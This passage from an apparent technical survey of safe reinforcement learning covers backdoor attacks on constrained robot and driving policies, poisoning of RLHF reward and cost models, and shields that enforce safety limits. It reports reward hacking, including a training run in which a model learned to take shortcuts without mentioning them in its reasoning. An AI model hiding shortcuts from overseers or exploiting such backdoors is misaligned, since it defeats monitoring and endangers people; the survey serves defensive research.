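The condition comes from a worst case, so an attack can succeed without meeting it. The violation rates remain valid whatever Θ is, but the theorem may not apply to the experiments. If it does, no honest score in the trigger states was below −0.5, and the false rewards were at least 100 times as large as any honest penalty there. A simple check on the range of rewards would probably have flagged the false ones.

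An even better check in this setting is to recompute the reward from the recorded states, which anyone with the safety rule can do because the reward is a known function of the trajectory. This would expose the weak passive attack, which changes only rewards. Jiang and colleagues suggest a similar comparison of rewards with sensor data and, for falsified states, a model that predicts what the sensors should read. Neither helps if the whole simulator is untrustworthy and the user keeps no independent record, and they consider an untrustworthy third-party simulator the most practical route of attack.

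### Copying a safe model and an unsafe one

PNAct, an attack by Guo and colleagues, works on ordinary constrained policies without falsifying any rewards or costs. The attacker runs the whole training process and then gives the policy to a user, who may have outsourced the training or downloaded the model.

The attacker first trains a safe model with a constrained method, and an unsafe one with plain PPO, which ignores cost. The backdoored policy then learns to copy one and avoid the other. In each state s, its loss for continuous actions is

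$$w\,d\big(\pi(s),a^{+}\big)-(1-w)\,d\big(\pi(s),a^{-}\big),$$

where d measures the distance between two actions and w is a weight. In normal states, a⁺ is the safe model's action and a⁻ the unsafe model's. In states with the trigger, they swap.

The tests used three robots from Safety-Gymnasium that must reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards. The field also contains five vases, normally in random positions. Arranging them in a particular cross shape triggers the backdoor, so an attacker can activate it without touching the robot or its sensors. The table shows results for the simple PointGoal robot with TRPO-Lagrangian as the safe model, a cost limit of 25, and the trigger present in about one in five training episodes.

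| Policy | Reward, normal | Cost, normal | Reward, trigger | Cost, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe model | 22.5 | 28.2 | 22.2 | 31.4 |
| Unsafe model | 26.3 | 54.8 | 24.8 | 52.7 |
| Backdoored policy | 21.0 | 22.9 | 24.3 | 55.2 |

When the vases were arranged in the cross, the backdoored policy matched the unsafe model almost exactly. The arrangement barely changed the cost of the other two models, so it alone does not explain the result.

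In PointGoal, the safe model without the backdoor exceeded the cost limit, while the backdoored copy stayed within it. Four of the nine safe models exceeded the limit of 25 under normal conditions. Guo and colleagues suggest that pushing the backdoored policy away from the unsafe model's actions makes it more cautious. A user who chose the PointGoal policy with the lower cost would have picked the backdoored one.

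#### Spread and failures

Costs varied widely between episodes, with a reported spread for the backdoored PointGoal policy of 20 without the trigger and 32 with it. If these are standard deviations, as their size suggests, the averages over 100 episodes have standard errors of about 2 and 3. The rise in average cost from 22.9 without the trigger to 55.2 with it is far too large to be due to chance. It is less certain that the policy meets the limit of 25 without the trigger, because 22.9 is only about one standard error below it.

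Guo and colleagues tried 45 combinations of robot, safe model and trigger frequency. Five failed at least one of their criteria, and in all five the trigger appeared in only about one in 20 or 25 training episodes. In three of these, all with the Ant or Point robot, the policy stayed within the limit when the trigger appeared. In a fourth, it also stayed within the limit but earned less reward than usual.

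The fifth exceeded the limit even without the trigger, with a cost of 25.6. Some of the 40 successes are also doubtful. One had a cost of 24.99 without the trigger and 25.78 with it, a difference well within the noise.

### Other vehicles as triggers

In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) used traffic as the trigger for a backdoor in a simulated self-driving car. In one version, the car suddenly turns left when two others pass it at the same time, one on each side. The attacker is a company hired to label driving data, and can alter the dataset but not the training method.

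Poisoned trajectories made up 10% of the data. Chen and colleagues added an equal number of trajectories in which the traffic only resembles the trigger, such as a single car passing, and the victim drives correctly. Without these additions, similar traffic also set off the backdoor, with failure rates of 78% to 100% on the medium and hard roads. Including them reduced the rates to between 9% and 13%.

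Poisoned agents trained with COptiDICE behaved almost normally until the two cars passed. On easy roads, the poisoned agent earned a reward of 368 without the trigger, against 388 for a clean agent, and always reached its destination. With the trigger, it earned 8 and never arrived. Unlike the hard-to-notice failures that Guo and colleagues produced, this one is visible as a fall in reward, but only after the car has crashed.

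Filtering the data by cost did not stop the attack. One learner copied only trajectories with a recorded cost below 10, much like the filter that did well in Haroon and Fleming's tests. The poisoned trajectories had low costs, so they passed, and the resulting agent failed in 71% to 92% of episodes with the trigger. Even without the trigger, it failed in 35% to 48% of episodes. A constrained sequence model did somewhat better, but still failed in 65% to 73% of triggered episodes.

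Two training-time defences also gave limited protection. Smoothing the recorded actions cut failures from 100% to 21–31% when the backdoor made the car brake suddenly, but did nothing when it made the car turn left. Limiting the size of each training update and adding noise, the technique behind the privacy-based certificates, prevented no failures.

The trigger is rare in real traffic, but long road tests or ordinary drivers might still find the backdoor by accident. In recordings from American roads, Chen and colleagues found that 0.13% of passing events, or about one in 770, matched the pattern. If passing events are independent, a test drive with 1,000 of them has a 73% chance of including at least one match.

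### Finding and removing a backdoor

Most defences were built for backdoors that lower reward, and many look for that drop to detect them. The table shows what five of these defences rely on.

| Defence | Main clue | Needs the network's weights | Needs clean data | Retrains the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD (2023) | abnormal reward | yes | yes | yes |
| PolicyCleanse (2023) | opponent's moves that lower reward | yes | no | yes |
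| Provable sanitisation (2022) | observations unlike clean ones | no | yes | no |
| BehaviorGuard (2026) | unusual action probabilities | no | yes | no |
| Plan2Cleanse (2026) | inputs that lower reward | no | no | no |

BIRD tries to reconstruct the trigger and then fine-tunes the policy to ignore it. Guo and colleagues argue that BIRD would not work on their backdoor, because it searches for triggers that the policy's value estimates associate with high reward, and their attack does not falsify rewards. They also rule out PolicyCleanse, which needs a competitive game because it trains an opponent to provoke the backdoor. Both arguments are plausible, but Guo and colleagues did not test either defence.

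Provable sanitisation, by Bharti and colleagues, removes the parts of each observation that do not fit the patterns in clean data. This suits triggers such as a patch of odd pixels. It would probably do little against a passive trigger, which consists of ordinary states, or against five vases that are each in a normal place for a vase. It can also reduce performance when no trigger is present. In Yu and colleagues' tests, it raised the triggered Breakout score from 33 to 221, but cut the untriggered score from 445 to 212.

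#### Watching actions instead of rewards

BehaviorGuard, the method of Yu and colleagues, ignores reward altogether. From clean runs, it records the mean μ_k and standard deviation σ_k of the probability that the policy gives to each action k. During deployment, it compares the current probabilities p_k with these:

$$\text{drift}=\tfrac12\sum_k\Big(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\Big)^2 .$$

(The full formula adds a tiny constant to σ_k to avoid dividing by zero.) If the drift exceeds the 95th percentile of clean values for five steps in a row, then half the time the method replaces the policy's action with the most common clean action for that time step.

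BehaviorGuard restored the triggered score on Breakout to 518, slightly above the clean score. Yu and colleagues measure recovery on a scale where 1 means a return to clean performance. When attackers kept their false rewards within normal bounds, BIRD's recovery fell from 0.88 to 0.64, while BehaviorGuard's stayed above 1. BehaviorGuard is the most promising of the five for triggers that leave reward intact, but Yu and colleagues tested it only on games without a cost limit.

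This method could fail on a constrained policy, because an unsafe action is often an ordinary action taken in the wrong place. Suppose a delivery robot drives straight over the 20% of crossings that are clear and waits at the rest, always with certainty. The mean probability of driving on is 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The drift is 4 whenever the robot drives on and 0.25 whenever it waits. Since a fifth of clean steps have a drift of 4, the 95th percentile, which is the method's threshold for stepping in, is also 4. A backdoored robot that drives over every crossing never exceeds that threshold, so the method never steps in. The robot's average drift would rise from 1 to 4, which the method's separate test of whole episodes might detect, but only after the robot had driven over crossings with people on them.

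The replacement action is another problem. The usual action at step 200 may be a reasonable substitute in an Atari game, but it could steer a robot into a hazard if the hazards move between episodes. Yu and colleagues also leave to future work the case of attackers who deliberately keep the drift small.

#### Searching for high cost

*Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) searches for triggers by trying sequences of inputs or opponent moves in a simulator and exploring the most promising ones further. It found the trigger in over 99% of attempts in a simulated contest between humanoid robots. When a known trigger appears in deployment, the method plans a few steps ahead to find a safer action, which raised the compromised policy's win rate from 35% to 53%.

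The search counts an input sequence as a trigger only if it leads to low reward, so it would miss Guo and colleagues' arrangement of vases, which slightly raises reward. It seems the method could search for high cost instead, still without needing the network's weights or clean data. But it would need a simulator that records true costs, and the search could be hard. Five vases have ten coordinates, and with only 20 possible values for each there are about 10¹³ combinations. A guided search can handle that many only if arrangements close to the trigger already raise the cost a little. The near misses that Chen, Feng and colleagues added to their driving data train a policy to behave normally in just those cases, so the search would have no rise in cost to follow.

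## Constrained training of language models with learned costs

An engineer can often write a robot's cost function as a formula, such as one unit for each step in a forbidden zone. Nobody has a formula for the harm in a written answer, so constrained training of language models first learns the cost from people's judgements. False judgements can corrupt the learned cost. The policy can also learn to produce harmful answers that the learned cost scores as safe, even if every judgement was honest.

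### Safe RLHF step by step

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In CMDP terms, the state is the user's prompt and the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model. Most of this research treats the whole answer y to a prompt x as one action with one reward and one cost, so discounting does not apply.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on people's comparisons of answers. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, combined it with a cost limit. Their method has four steps:

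1. Annotators label each answer as harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories. They then rank answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
2. A reward model R learns from the helpfulness rankings. Training adjusts it so that the probability of people preferring y to y′ is σ(R(x, y) − R(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
3. A cost model C learns from the harm rankings and the labels.
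4. PPO trains the policy on R − λC, with a further penalty for moving far from the starting model.

For a pair in which y is the more harmful answer, the cost model minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\big(C(x,y)-C(x,y')\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s\,C(x,y)\big)-\ln\sigma\big(s'\,C(x,y')\big),$$

where s and s′ are +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The first term gives the more harmful answer the higher score. The other two push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below it.

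Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to score zero or less. Reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee that, so they limited the average:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}[R(x,y)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)]\le\kappa .$$

The multiplier λ then rises and falls as it does when training a robot, but it depends on a moving average of the cost model's scores instead of a measured cost.

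They applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and from the second round added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful answers. The share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people also rated the final model more helpful. Seven fixed penalty weights between 0.01 and 100 all gave a worse balance of helpfulness and harmlessness, as judged by GPT-4.

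### What the limit measures

The limit κ applies to a network's average score on the training prompts, which is a poor measure of how many answers are harmful. A score of 0 means that the cost model puts the chance of harm at one half, and a score of 5 means 99%. Suppose that 80% of answers score −5 and 20% score 10. The average is −2, which meets a limit of 0, although the cost model rates a fifth of the answers as almost certainly harmful. Safe answers can offset harmful ones here because scores can be negative, whereas the robot's costs could not fall below zero.

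The cost model can also be wrong in either of two ways that Wang and colleagues distinguish, even when the language model meets the cost limit. A specification error leaves a hazard out of the cost, as would happen with a harm outside the annotators' 14 categories. In cost underestimation, the cost covers the hazard but the predicted value is too low.

In Dai and colleagues' tests, their cost models classified between 85% and 96% of answers correctly. The Safe RLHF cost model did much worse in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), which tested it on the Safe RLHF policy's answers to 1,000 other prompts. It classified only 94 answers as harmless, and experts agreed with 86 of those. But the experts confirmed that at least 714 of the 1,000 answers were harmless, so the cost model had wrongly flagged at least 628. One reply it wrongly flagged told a novelist to call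 a locksmith.

Pandit and colleagues blame both sensitivity to alarming words and the rankings. When annotators rank two harmless answers, they must mark one as more harmful, and training raises that answer's score, possibly above zero. Five answers to a prompt give ten such pairs but only five labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of answers.

False alarms of this kind make a policy too cautious. They raise the average score, so λ rises and the policy becomes less helpful in order to avoid answers that are actually harmless.

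### Guarantees about a learned score

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, apply the Seldonian approach to this problem. Their method, HC-RLHF, trains a candidate under a stricter limit, requiring its average cost-model score plus a multiple of the score's standard deviation to stay within κ. The candidate must then pass the usual Seldonian test on held-back data, which here requires an upper confidence bound on its average score to be within κ.

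The theorem assumes that sample averages follow a normal distribution and that users send the same mix of prompts as in training. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that people may make harmful requests more often, or reword them to avoid detection.

A less obvious weakness is that Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model on rankings alone, without the two classification terms that Dai and colleagues use. Rankings depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would fit the data equally well. The labels therefore don't place zero at the boundary between harmless and harmful answers, and a certificate that the average cost is below zero has no fixed relation to how many answers are harmful.

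In 30 trials with a permitted failure rate of δ = 0.1, HC-RLHF never returned a policy over the limit. This is just enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below 10%. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the trials do not show whether the test would reject a bad one. The trials also used the same cost model to determine what counted as a failure. GPT-4, a more independent judge, rated HC-RLHF's answer less harmful than Safe RLHF's on 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful on 29, a modest advantage.

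Pandit and colleagues change both the cost model and the multiplier. Their cost model, trained on 2,500 labelled answers with no rankings, outputs a number between 0 and 1. If those numbers are accurate probabilities, their average is the share of harmful answers, which is a much better quantity to limit. Their policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R]-\lambda\max\big(0,\;\mathbb{E}[C]-\kappa\big)$$

with λ fixed. The penalty applies only to cost above the limit, so λ does not have to be exactly right. For the delivery robot with two routes, any λ above 4 would give the correct 20% mix.

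They give a proof that the best policy's average cost exceeds κ by at most ε if λ ≥ R_max/ε, where every reward lies between −R_max and R_max. But two policies' average rewards can differ by as much as 2R_max, so the condition should be λ ≥ 2R_max/ε. In the experiments, they chose a moderate λ by trial without using R_max, so the theorem gives no numerical bound for the policies they trained. As they state, the theorem also limits only the average cost.

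On 120 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests to get past safety training, their cost model flagged 98 of Safe RLHF's answers and 14 of their new policy's. But they had trained the new policy against that same cost model. When people compared the two policies' answers to 1,172 prompts, they judged the new policy's answer less harmful on 677 and Safe RLHF's on 455. This margin is much smaller, though the two results are not directly comparable because the prompts differ.

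Work from 2026 mostly changes how training uses the cost score:

- *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) constrains the whole distribution of scores. For every threshold, the policy should exceed it no more often than a reference policy does, which stops very safe answers from paying for very harmful ones.
- *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) modifies the updates of both the policy and λ to make training more stable, and proves convergence for the final policy and not just for an average over training.
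- *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) leaves the language model unchanged and applies the trade-off between reward and cost when it generates answers.

All three still rely on a learned cost. Researchers also reuse published cost models. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes its cost signal from a model that Dai and colleagues' group released. An error in one popular cost model can therefore affect many policies whose developers never handled the original labels.

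### How a false label reaches the policy

Suppose that annotators falsely label a fraction f of one kind of harmful answer as harmless. Ignoring the rankings, the cost model fits these labels best with a score of

$$C=\ln\frac{1-f}{f}.$$

With 10% false labels the score is 2.2, with 50% it is 0, and with 90% it is −2.2. Because the score depends on the fraction of false labels within that kind of answer, an attacker can reverse the scores for a topic or odd phrase that appears in only 0.1% of the data by falsifying a very small share of all labels.

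The multiplier λ is unlikely to change much. If one in a thousand prompts is affected, a fall of 4.4 in the scores of those prompts lowers the average by 0.0044. If the affected prompts are common, the average falls noticeably and λ falls with it, which weakens the penalty on every other kind of harm.

For the policy, the reversed score turns a penalty into a bonus. Say that a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a refusal has a reward of 1:

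| Labels | Multiplier λ | Harmful answer, R − λC | Refusal, R − λC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (scores 2.2 and −2.2) | 1 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Reversed (scores −2.2 and 2.2) | 1 | 5.2 | −1.2 |
| Reversed (scores −2.2 and 2.2) | 2 | 7.4 | −3.4 |

Raising λ now pushes the policy further towards the harmful answer. If the policy exceeds its limit because of an unrelated harm, the rise in λ that should make it safer also strengthens the poisoned behaviour. By contrast, the false zeros recorded by the robot's monitor could at most remove the penalty.

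A final test with the same cost model cannot detect the poisoning. HC-RLHF would score the poisoned answers as safe on its held-out prompts too, and its confidence bound would correctly bound the learned cost rather than the actual harm.

### Poisoned feedback and poisoned documents

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, measured how much false preferences affect a model trained with ordinary RLHF. They built on the Safe RLHF code but trained on a single reward for harmlessness, with no cost limit. Their hypothetical attacker is an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful of two answers as better. To simulate this, they altered a random share of the comparisons in a public dataset of about 42,500.

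The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters gave the less harmful answer the higher score.

| Poisoned share | Without the secret word | With the secret word |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% |
| 0.5% | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% |

About 212 false comparisons were enough to push the reward model's accuracy below chance when the word was present. Accuracy without the word did not fall, so an ordinary test of the model would not have revealed the drop.

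The final language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. With the standard training schedule, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons, or roughly 2,100, were false. The trigger word then drew harmful answers even on topics that the poisoned data did not cover. If PPO ran for two passes over the prompts instead of one, or if the attacker targeted one topic, 3% was enough. One reason the language model was harder to corrupt is that the attacker cannot write the answers used in reinforcement learning, so the policy itself has to produce a harmful answer to a triggered prompt before the reward model can reinforce it.

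Rando and Tramèr assumed that nobody checks the labels and that developers reuse the attacker's prompts in the PPO stage. Checking labels is difficult because honest annotators often disagree. In the Safe RLHF project, annotators agreed on only about two thirds of safety judgements, so a few percent of malicious labels could easily pass for ordinary disagreement.

For big models, it matters a lot whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of records. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in pretraining, when a model learns from a very large collection of text. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and found that a near-constant number of poisoned documents was enough for an attack to succeed at every size.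 The largest dataset was 43 times the smallest, so the share of poisoned text an attacker needed fell by about the same factor. They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task.

The 5% poisoning rate in Rando and Tramèr's study is hard to extrapolate to larger datasets. They compared two model sizes but kept the dataset size fixed, so their results do not show whether poisoning a dataset ten times larger would take 21,000 false comparisons or still about 2,100. Developers therefore can't assume that a larger dataset is harder to poison.

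Neither study used a constrained objective, and the constrained methods described above were tested with uncorrupted labels. It is therefore unclear how much poisoned data a language model trained under a cost limit can tolerate. The separate cost model gives an attacker a more direct target, but the attacker has to falsify the harm labels as well as the rankings.

### Errors that the policy finds by itself

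Reward hacking, in which a policy exploits a faulty signal, can happen even when nobody has tampered with the signal. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) simulates a model that learns from its users' feedback. Most of the danger comes from what the paper calls gameable users, who approve of answers that please them now but harm them later. Other users' feedback roughly matches the true reward, so a model can learn to give harmful answers only to gameable users. A limit on average cost is weak protection against this, even with an accurate cost model, because harmless answers to everyone else can keep the average low.

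In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) show how a small error in a learned safety limit can grow. They study selection among finished answers, not training. A language model writes N answers, a learned filter removes those it scores as unsafe, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. Safety hacking occurs when the chosen answer passes the filter but is unsafe.

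Suppose that 1% of answers are unsafe, pass the filter and have a higher reward score than any safe answer could get. The chance that at least one appears among N answers is

$$1-(1-0.01)^N,$$

which is 63% for N = 100 and 99% for N = 500. The filter's average error stays tiny throughout. What matters is whether its mistakes include the answers with the highest reward scores, and a harder search is more likely to find them.

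Wachi and colleagues tested this with 714 harmful prompts and 256 answers to each, using a separate classifier to decide which answers were truly unsafe. With the reward model from Safe RLHF, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% when the system wrote one answer to 13.4% when it chose among 256. With a different reward model and the same answers and filter, it fell to 6.8%. A better reward model can therefore reduce harm without a better safety filter.

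They also bound the damage when selection stays close to a random choice among the accepted answers. If a share u of those answers is unsafe, and D is the χ² divergence between the two distributions (a measure of how much they differ), the chance of an unsafe choice is at most

$$u+\sqrt{D\,u(1-u)} .$$

For u = 0.01 and D = 1, this is about 11%. The bound does not grow with N, but it cannot remove the unsafe answers that the filter let in.

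Training is a search over policies rather than a fixed list of answers, and Wachi and colleagues say their theorems do not cover searches that adapt to earlier scores. They suspect that such searches could amplify errors more. Dai and colleagues limited this risk by collecting new labels for the current policy's answers in each round, so people could correct the scores of answers the policy had just started to produce.

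### The Gemini 4 Argon training error

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read that reasoning for signs of cheating. In October 2026, Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this written reasoning in one of its training runs.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. Over its course:

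- Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning shortcuts, although it comes from only one small run.

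The 61% is misleading. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 89 open and 11 silent, there were 126 by the end, about 80 open and 46 silent. Open shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, while silent ones roughly quadrupled.

The penalty was meant to reduce shortcuts, but it measured what the model wrote about them. The model could lower the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about cheating, and training rewarded both equally. Similarly, a robot can lower its recorded cost by moving through a camera's blind spot. The language model's case is worse in one respect, because developers would also have used the written reasoning to notice the problem. Dragan and Popa give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

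This method used a penalty with no stated limit and no multiplier that responds to violations, and nobody had claimed a guarantee. A penalty keeps applying pressure for as long as training can reduce the measured quantity. Under a cost limit, the pressure would ease once the recorded cost fell below κ, so the model might have less incentive to hide the remaining shortcuts.

But a limit on the same measurement would have falsely certified the policy as safe. If the recorded cost were the number of open shortcuts and the limit were 85, the policy in the example would start over the limit at 89 and end within it at 80, while its true cost rose from 100 to 126. The multiplier would then fall, because it depends only on the recorded cost.

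Detecting shortcuts that a model does not disclose requires a kind of evidence that training does not penalise. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) notes that people and language models can both be unreliable judges of reward hacking, and so plants known loopholes in programming tasks where software can detect when a model uses one. In *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Cawley (2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. If the test measured what the models wrote rather than what they did, the lower rate could mean that they hid their cheating better, not that they cheated less.

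## Enforcing the constraint outside the learned policy

A shield works outside the policy and replaces unsafe actions whatever the policy has learned, so it can stop even a badly trained or backdoored policy. But the shield needs its own information, which can also be wrong.

### How a shield works

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, introduced shields to reinforcement learning. An engineer supplies a safety rule and a model of what the environment can do. The model can be coarse and needs no probabilities, but it must include everything that might happen. The construction has four steps:

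1. List the states in which the rule is intact.
2. Remove every state where no action is certain to lead to a state still on the list.
3. Repeat step 2 until there is nothing left to remove. The remaining states are the winning region, from which the robot can always keep the rule.
4. While the robot runs, replace any action that might leave this region with one that cannot.

Consider a robot on this grid:

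| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | start | | | goal |
| **B** | | belt → | belt → | people |

The robot can move up, down, left or right, except on the conveyor belt, which carries it one cell to the right whatever it does. The rule is never to enter B4.

The list starts with the other seven cells. The first round removes B3, because the belt always carries the robot from there into B4. The second removes B2, which always leads to B3. The third removes nothing, so the winning region is A1 to A4 and B1. The shield blocks moving right from B1 and moving down from A2, A3 or A4. A rule that checked only the next step would block just the move down from A4 and let the robot onto the belt, which would carry it to B4 whatever action it took.

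Rules can also involve time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve, once opened, must stay open for at least three seconds. Up to 2 litres can flow in each second, and there may be no outflow, so the shield has to stop the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

The grid also shows how a shield fails:

- If the model leaves out the belt, the shield treats B2 as an ordinary cell and lets the robot enter it.
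- If the camera places the robot in A1 when it is in B1, the shield allows it to move right, onto the belt.
- If nobody has labelled B4 as unsafe, the shield blocks nothing.

The shield can fail if its model, camera or labels are wrong, but none of these errors involves the policy's training data. If all three are right, the shield keeps the robot off the belt even when an attacker has erased every cost from the training log. An attacker who falsifies observations after deployment can defeat both the policy and the shield if they share a sensor, so the shield should have its own.

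Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee no longer holds once the environment does something that the model rules out. Such an event proves the model wrong, so the software should at least raise an alarm.

### Keeping the shield on after training

A shield can give the policy a list of permitted actions to choose from, or let it choose freely and then correct any choice that isn't permitted. The second design requires a decision about what the policy should learn from a corrected action.

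Suppose the policy proposes moving right from B1 and the shield moves the robot up instead. If training credits the resulting reward to "right", the two moves look equally good, and the finished policy may propose "right" every time. This is harmless while the shield is on, but without it the robot ends up on the belt. Training can instead penalise unsafe proposals, but the finished policy may still make some. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore conclude that the shield must stay on after training with either method.

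Adding a shield only after training can hurt performance. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) found that policies trained with a shield performed better than policies given one afterwards. A policy trained without a shield may learn to rely on unsafe actions, and it can then perform badly when the shield replaces them. It is therefore best to use the shield both during training and after deployment.

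### Shields that allow some risk

A common objection is that shields are too cautious. Suppose each move along row A has a 1% chance of landing the robot one row too low. Moving right from A1 could put it on the belt, so the shield blocks the move and the robot never reaches its goal. But the risk for the whole trip is only 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3%, which the owner might accept.

The shield in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* allows this trip by keeping a risk budget. If b(s) is the permitted probability of future harm in state s, an action must satisfy

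$$\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s')\le b(s),$$

and no state's budget may be lower than the smallest risk achievable from there. With a starting budget of 5%, the first move has a 1% chance of certain harm, so the budget in A2 can be at most (0.05 − 0.01)/0.99 ≈ 4.0%. It then falls to 3.1% and 2.1%, and the robot reaches the goal. With a starting budget of 1%, the robot could set out on only about a third of its trips.

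The paper tested this shield on six simulated tasks with risk limits between 0.1% and 5%. The policies stayed within the limits throughout training. On the four tasks where the robot earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, they ended with an average reward of 1 or close to it, so the shield barely reduced their final reward. The policies learned more slowly than without a shield, particularly where the shortest route led through lava.

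#### No shield is both safe and fully permissive

Ideally, a shield would stop every policy that exceeds the risk limit and never interfere with one that meets it. But *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems where no shield can do both.

For example, suppose a dispatcher sends a robot to the east or west wing of a building with equal probability. Each wing has a shortcut with a 10% chance of hurting someone, and the limit is 5%. A policy that takes the shortcut in only one wing has a risk of 5%, which is allowed. A policy that takes both has a risk of 10%. The robot's actions in the east wing don't show what it would have done in the west. A shield that allows both shortcuts therefore allows the policy with a 10% risk, while a shield that blocks one of them interferes with the policy that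 takes only that shortcut, even though that policy meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues solve this by choosing some risky actions to permit in advance. Their method goes through a log of the policy's choices and permits each one if the worst policy the shield would then allow is still within the risk limit. The table shows results for policies that ignore safety, with a risk limit of 20%. The δ-shield is an older design that blocks an action if it raises the risk too much in a single step. "Allowed" is the share of actions the shield did not block.

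| Task | Risk, no shield | Zero-risk shield, allowed | δ-shield, risk / allowed | Shield built from log, risk / allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slippery corridor | 12.5% | 2% | 12.5% / 74% | 12.5% / 97% |
| Power management | 47.9% | 77% | 47.9% / 100% | 9.7% / 91% |
| Drone, small map | 24.0% | 21% | 24.0% / 100% | 20.0% / 66% |
| Drone, large map | 91.2% | 16% | 13.9% / 92% | 20.0% / 74% |

The corridor policy already meets the limit, yet the zero-risk shield blocks 98% of its actions. The δ-shield breaks the limit on two tasks because it checks each step separately, so small risks can add up. The shield built from a log always meets the limit and usually blocks far fewer actions than the zero-risk shield. The share of allowed actions only roughly indicates lost reward, since blocking one essential action can ruin a task.

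This construction also keeps the shield safe when the log is falsified, because it checks every addition against the model. False entries could still use up the risk allowance on useless actions, because the order of the additions affects which later ones fit within the limit. Heck and colleagues assume, however, that the model is completely known.

### When nobody has a model

The main practical objection to shields is that they need a reliable model, which is rarely available. The model only has to cover what matters for safety, however, which partly answers the objection. In a Pacman task, *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* modelled the player and the ghost but left out the coins. The resulting model still had more than 100,000 states, which the method could handle.

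Another answer is to estimate the model from samples. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, put a confidence interval around each transition probability and build a shield that is safe for every model within the intervals. If an event never happens in N samples, the upper end of its interval is

$$1-(\tau/2)^{1/N},$$

where τ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. With 1,000 transitions and a 5% chance of any error, τ is 0.00005. The shield then has to allow for a 10% chance of the unseen event after 100 samples, 1.1% after 1,000 and 0.05% after 20,000.

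Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared these robust shields with simpler ones that treat the observed frequencies as exact. The simpler shields often earned high rewards but frequently missed the safety threshold with small or moderate samples. The robust shields met the threshold but earned less reward when samples were few. With more samples, their results came close to those obtained with a known model. For some tasks, the smallest samples left so much uncertainty that no shield could meet the threshold. Each evaluation had only 15 episodes, so one violation changes the measured safety rate by almost seven percentage points.

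The intervals account for having few samples but not for the samples being wrong, so more data from an inaccurate simulator can make the shield less safe. Take the earlier example of a robot arm that jams on 0.1% of steps in reality and never in its simulator, and suppose that the model lists a jam as possible. After 1,000 simulated samples, the interval extends to 1.1% and includes the true rate. After 20,000, it extends only to 0.05% and excludes the true rate.

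*ProSh* (2025) uses a learned critic instead of a model to estimate risk. Its safety guarantee depends on the critic's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. If the critic learns from false costs, the shield is unreliable for the same reason as the policy.

### Control barrier functions

Grids suit problems with a limited number of states. For machines that move continuously, engineers often use a control barrier function. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey the theory. The engineer defines a function h(x) that is zero or positive in safe states x and negative in unsafe ones. Every control input u must then satisfy

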